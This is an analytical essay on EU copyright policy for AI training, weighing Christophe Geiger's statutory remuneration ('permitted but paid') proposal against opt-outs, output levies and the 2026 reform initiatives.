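The Court of Justice could clarify the territorial question in Like Company's case against Google, but it probably won't. *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, an article by Andres Guadamuz reposted by IE-Forum, reports that Szpunar asked Google at the hearing where the training had taken place. He referred to the Rome II Regulation, under which the law of that country would apply.

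In his opinion, Szpunar first considers whether EU law can protect rights owners against training outside the EU, then discusses reproduction and the TDM exception. All of this is in the hypothetical part of the opinion, so if the judges follow his advice, they will have no reason to rule on foreign training.

Territory is less of an obstacle to claims about a chatbot's answers. Szpunar considers that the press publishers' right can govern Google's use of news articles in Gemini's answers without violating the territorial principle. A European publisher may therefore have a better chance of challenging the use of its articles in those answers than the earlier copying to train the model.

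An article by Bonadio, Geiger and four colleagues argues that training as such is not reproduction. If they are right, Recital 106 would cover little beyond the collection and preparation of the data, because it applies only to "copyright-relevant acts".

### What follows from Geiger's own arguments

Geiger takes no position on recital 106 in the CEPA article. He does warn there that opt-outs may lead developers to train on works from regions outside the EU's rules, but that concerns where the works come from, while the recital concerns where they are copied. The two can differ, since a company in Virginia can copy French novels.

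Still, his warning has implications for recital 106, because opt-outs remove European works from a model only if the developer has to respect them. If the recital is ineffective, a company that trains in the United States can still use French novels whose rightholders have opted out, and the gaps appear mainly in models trained in Europe, including those of the start-ups Geiger wants to help. If the recital works, European developers are no longer at a disadvantage, but the gaps spread to every model on the EU market. Neither outcome suits someone who wants both competitive start-ups and models that reflect Europe's languages and cultures.

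A common international rule would avoid this choice, and Geiger calls for international harmonisation in his 2024 article on generative AI and human rights. Such harmonisation does not look likely soon. According to Encompass' *Copyright Is becoming industrial policy*, the US Department of Justice asked a Manhattan court on 1 September 2026 to treat the training of large language models as fair use, which needs no licence, and warned that a stricter approach would weaken national security. A government that takes this view has little reason to agree to a treaty requiring American companies to respect European opt-outs.

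## Paying authors by law in place of the opt-out

Geiger wants the law to let AI companies train on copyrighted works without permission but require the commercial ones to pay the authors. Copyright lawyers call this "permitted but paid", or a statutory remuneration right. In *The Forgotten Creator*, Geiger and Iaia (2024) present it as a compromise that keeps Europe attractive for AI development without pushing human authors aside. Geiger, Giancarlo Frosio and Oleksandr Bulayenko had already proposed a statutory payment for commercial text and data mining in 2018.

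### Where the duty to pay comes from

Geiger starts from the human right that protects authors' "moral and material interests". An author has a material interest in earning from her work, but she can do so without being able to forbid its use. In 2005, the UN committee that interprets the parallel clause in the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights similarly wrote that states can protect these interests through one-time payments as well as through temporary exclusive rights.

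Geiger concludes that authors must receive fair pay for commercial use of their work, unless a competing human right justifies free use. He would keep some uses free, such as those that serve political or scientific debate. Training a commercial model can also serve people's freedom of expression, but in his view that only justifies access to the works if authors are paid.

Geiger's main precedent is the Schoolbook decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, from 7 July 1971. German law let publishers include authors' works in collections for schools without asking or paying them. The Court accepted that the public interest outweighed the author's power to refuse, but wrote that authors did not therefore have to make their works "available to the general public free of charge".

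The decision interprets the property clause of the German constitution, so it does not bind the EU. It also concerned authors who could no longer refuse the use of their work. Under Article 4 of the 2019 directive, rightholders can still refuse, and one who puts a novel online without reserving the right has arguably chosen not to charge for mining. The Schoolbook reasoning is a good argument for paying authors if the EU abolishes the opt-out, but it gives little reason to abolish the opt-out.

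Geiger's human rights argument has a similar gap, because it doesn't show that the payment must be statutory. He writes that legislatures can secure fair pay through statutory remuneration rights or through mandatory rules for authors' contracts. An EU law that kept the opt-out and guaranteed authors a share of every licence fee would therefore seem to satisfy his demand for fair pay. His preference for a statutory payment depends instead on the practical case against licensing, above all that nobody will negotiate a licence for most works.

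A new exception must also pass the three-step test. Geiger thinks payment helps with the second step, which protects a work's normal exploitation. Critics in Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* object on the first step, which allows exceptions only in special cases. They argue that a licence for virtually every work that could enter a dataset is hardly a special case.

Advocate General Szpunar thinks the present exception passes the test without payment. This weakens that objection, since the present exception is about as broad as Geiger's. But rightholders can opt out of the present exception and sell licences. Geiger's version would end that market, so it would conflict more seriously with normal exploitation and depend more on payment to pass the test.

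### How the scheme would work

Geiger proposes that commercial providers of generative AI pay for using protected works in training. Use for scientific research would stay free of charge, and he would broaden the Article 3 exception that covers it. So that the system could start quickly, collective management organisations would collect and distribute the money, and might be the only permitted route for payment. Geiger calls these ideas preliminary, and some parts are still vague.

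In the CEPA article, Geiger suggests relating the amount to the actual or potential economic value of the works and adjusting it as the market changes, but he does not propose a rate. A regulator, preferably independent, would make sure that the payment did not shut out start-ups.

In his 2024 article, Geiger wants the money to go only to authors, not publishers or producers. The CEPA article is less clear because it also mentions the amount due to "rightsholders". Geiger and Iaia also worry that stars would receive most of the money, since many users ask for imitations of famous artists. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Digital Constitutionalism and Copyright*, a summary of their article, they want empirical studies of this risk and expect redistribution could direct some of the money to niche creators.

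Authors would keep a limited moral right to object, but this right is better suited to specialised models with an offensive purpose than to general-purpose models. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its provider trains it long before a user asks for something offensive. In practice, an author could usually object only to particular outputs, most easily when her work is recognisable in them. Copyright law would still apply to outputs, so a company that had paid to use works in training could be liable if its model reproduced a protected song.

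A single member state could hardly introduce Geiger's proposal by itself. In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), the Court of Justice rejected a French scheme that let a collective organisation license out-of-print books without ensuring that each author knew about it and could object. The proposal needs an amendment to the 2019 directive.

### The private-copying levy

Geiger takes the private-copying levy as his model. Germany introduced the first one in 1965, when people were recording music at home on tape. Rightholders could not find these copies without intruding into private homes, so German law allowed the copying and added a charge to the price of recording equipment. EU law lets member states do the same. Collective management organisations share the proceeds among authors and other rightholders.

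Geiger cites a study by the organisations themselves, which found that private-copying levies raised EUR 1,046 million worldwide in 2018, about EUR 1,019 million of it in Europe. Europe therefore already has a way to collect and distribute large sums for uses that nobody can track. If five million authors shared the worldwide total equally, each would get about EUR 209 a year. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle a single American lawsuit over books from pirate sites.

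The analogy holds only in part. Nobody could negotiate with every owner of a tape recorder, but relatively few companies train large models, and some already sign licences with publishers. The two cases are similar in that millions of authors cannot tell who has copied their work.

### When an author gains and when she loses

In an example with invented figures, an AI company would pay a publisher EUR 100 for a licence to train on a novel, and the novelist would get either nothing or EUR 25 of that, depending on her contract. A statutory payment of either EUR 100 or EUR 30 then replaces the licence. The law either gives the whole payment to the author or splits it equally between author and publisher.

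| Statutory payment | Who receives it | Author receives | If her contract gave her 0 | If her contract gave her 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUR 100 | Author alone | EUR 100 | gains 100 | gains 75 |
| EUR 100 | Equal split | EUR 50 | gains 50 | gains 25 |
| EUR 30 | Author alone | EUR 30 | gains 30 | gains 5 |
| EUR 30 | Equal split | EUR 15 | gains 15 | loses 10 |

The novelist with the bad contract always gains, while the one with the better contract gains if the statutory payment exceeds EUR 50 and is split equally, or if it exceeds EUR 25 and goes to authors alone. Administrative costs can turn her gain into a loss. If the collecting organisation keeps a fifth of the EUR 30, she receives EUR 24 and loses slightly even without sharing.

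The publisher loses in every case, because it would have kept at least EUR 75 of the licence fee and now gets at most EUR 50. It might try to recover the loss by paying smaller advances, and a rule that protects only the statutory payment would not prevent that.

If a company would have offered an author a licence, she at best breaks even under Geiger's scheme, because she would have received the whole fee by keeping her rights. Most bloggers and illustrators would realistically get no licence and no money otherwise, so even EUR 15 is a gain for them.

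### Charging for output instead

Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, also wants to remove copyright obstacles to training while making sure that authors earn from it. In *Win-Win* (2025), he proposes a different basis for the payment, a levy on the literary and artistic output of AI systems. Every company that offers such a system in the EU would owe the levy, wherever it trained the model. He supports the idea with the *domaine public payant*, an old theory under which users pay even for works whose copyright has expired.

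Geiger agrees with the result but gives several reasons for charging for training. A paid exception would assure developers that training is lawful while the question is still being disputed in court. It would also fit the European tradition of paid exceptions, for which there are already case law and rules for distributing money to creators. He expects less political support for a paid public domain, since people who defend the public domain may want authors to earn more but not want to charge for works that are free to use.

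The argument from legal certainty is weaker than it looks, because the certainty comes from the permission to train, which a legislature can combine with a levy on output. Developers will also need that certainty less if the Court of Justice adopts Szpunar's view that the present exception covers training. Geiger had also hoped that European developers might gain an advantage if American courts rejected fair use. He reports that one American court did so in February 2025, in a case about a legal search tool, but that two others accepted fair use for generative AI that June.

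Territorial scope is a harder problem for Geiger's proposal. A payment for copying normally applies only to copying in the EU, so a company that trains in Virginia would owe nothing. A start-up in Paris would pay while its largest American competitors did not, which is the opposite of what Geiger wants. In his slides, he acknowledges that Senftleben's levy handles this better. The EU could avoid the problem with very little change to Geiger's proposal by still allowing training but calculating the payment from each provider's sales in the EU.

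### Losing the right to refuse

The critics writing for Wolters Kluwer, who name Geiger and Iaia, object that a statutory remuneration right would leave authors with "a mere claim for remuneration". Nobody can refuse a licence under such a right, whereas under mandatory collective management an organisation can at least refuse one on its members' behalf.

In 2024 the Spanish government proposed collective licences for AI training that would also have covered rightholders outside the collective organisations. Geiger cites the plan as close in spirit to his own. The government withdrew it in January 2025 after creators protested.

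One can infer a partial answer to the objection from Geiger's argument. A novelist who has signed her rights away loses nothing, because only her publisher could have refused. But a photographer who kept her rights may not want a machine to imitate her at any price, and Geiger's moral right is too narrow to help her. The objection succeeds for authors like her. A defender of the scheme has to argue that many more authors would gain from it than would lose a power they actually use.

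### Who can set the right price?

Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, has criticised collectively set prices. A collective tariff replaces many separate bargains with one figure, and it is hard to know whether that figure is right. An organisation that represents everyone has no competitor to keep its demands down, while AI companies will argue that any payment hurts European innovation.

Geiger's suggestion to pay according to a work's economic value does not solve this. If payment depended on a work's contribution to the model, which he treats as negligible in his joint article on the Google case, most authors would get almost nothing. If it depended on commercial success, stars would get most of the money. Redistributing some of it to niche creators could correct this, but the payment would then be closer to cultural funding than to a price.

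Economists would also ask whether the payment leads to new work. A 2025 study for the European Parliament bases its economic case for copyright on encouraging future works, not insuring the income from old ones, and cites evidence that creators produce less after learning that companies use their works for AI training. Geiger thinks authors are owed money for commercial use of their work, whether or not payment makes them write more. A legislature that shared his view would pay for old novels in a dataset, whereas one that followed the economists would direct most of the money to new ones.

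These are good reasons to expect an imperfect tariff but weaker reasons to prefer licensing, since the market currently offers most authors no payment.

The technology industry says the EU needs no new payment. Brussels Signal (2026) quotes Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, a trade association, who wants the EU to enforce its existing laws: "Let the Copyright Directive and AI Act do their job." Enforcement would help rightholders whose opt-outs companies ignore, but not an author whose publisher never opted out, because neither law entitles her to any money.

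### The reform debate in 2026

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI that the German member Axel Voss had prepared. The resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), opens with two of the texts on which Geiger relies, Article 17(2) of the EU Charter and Article 27 of the Universal Declaration, but its proposals for the press differ from his. According to Communia's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026), Parliament asked the Commission to explore giving news publishers and broadcasters "full control" over AI uses of their content and requiring "explicit consent" for those uses. The resolution does not oblige the Commission to propose a law.

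Geiger, Bossi and Di Lazzaro (2026) responded to Parliament's text in April in *The Voss and Jensen Parliamentary Reports on Copyright and Generative AI*. They share Parliament's concern about pay for authors and performers but find "major incoherencies and contradictions" in the text. They expect the measures to fail both European AI developers and creators, and point to "permitted but paid" mechanisms as an alternative. The criticism fits Geiger's earlier work. He thinks only large companies can bear the costs of licensing, and a stronger right to refuse would add to those costs.

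Open Future, a think tank on digital policy, raised a similar objection. Its *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* argues that copyright has never given owners full control, and that a remuneration right pays creators while letting others build on their work.

Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI developer Mistral, also supports a payment, which his own company would have to make. He proposed a levy on the revenue of all commercial providers that market or operate models in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, the money would go to a European fund for new content and the cultural sector, and developers would be shielded from liability for training on material that is accessible online. Like Geiger's scheme, the levy would give developers legal certainty in exchange for payment. But a cultural fund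 can choose which projects to support, whereas Geiger wants authors to have a right to the money.

The Commission then ran a consultation on how to improve creators' pay while making it easier for AI providers to use protected content. On 10 November Open Future answered with the proposal that comes closest to Geiger's. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) would let companies train on publicly available content regardless of opt-outs. They would pay a percentage of their EU revenue from supplying models, wherever they trained them. Creators could not waive their claim to the money, and collective management would be mandatory. No payment would be due for research or for releasing open-source models.

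Open Future's plan differs from Geiger's. It would give rightholders part of the money, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers, and set aside another part for libraries, archives and public media. Content behind a paywall would stay outside the scheme, so its owners could still refuse or sell a licence. A newspaper with a paywall would therefore keep some of the control that Geiger would take away, but an illustrator who has to show her work publicly to find clients would not. Open Future would also charge for supply in the EU, which avoids the territorial weakness in Geiger's plan. It traces the proposal to its own paper of June 2025 and to Mistral's call for a levy, and it consulted Mistral during drafting.

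On 17 November, Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported that eleven EU states also wanted legislation. Three days later there were fifteen, including France, Poland and Spain, according to Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026).

Germany's plan is closer to Senftleben's than to Geiger's. *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026) describes a German paper of 27 November that would make companies pay when AI output competes directly with human work. Rightholders who allow training would receive royalties through collective organisations, and those who opt out could negotiate their own licences. Germany would keep the opt-out that Geiger wants to replace. It has not said how to decide whether an AI summary "directly competes" with a news article, though the whole payment would depend on that.

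Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reports that thirteen EU states, on Germany's initiative, called on 3 December for a revision of EU copyright rules so that AI companies pay creators. Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026) adds that they asked the Commission to consider a statutory right to remuneration for creators whose works are used to develop AI. Such a right is the core of Geiger's proposal, but it can exist alongside an opt-out, so the request does not commit these governments to abolishing the opt-out. Mills expects the Commission's draft in the first half of 2027.
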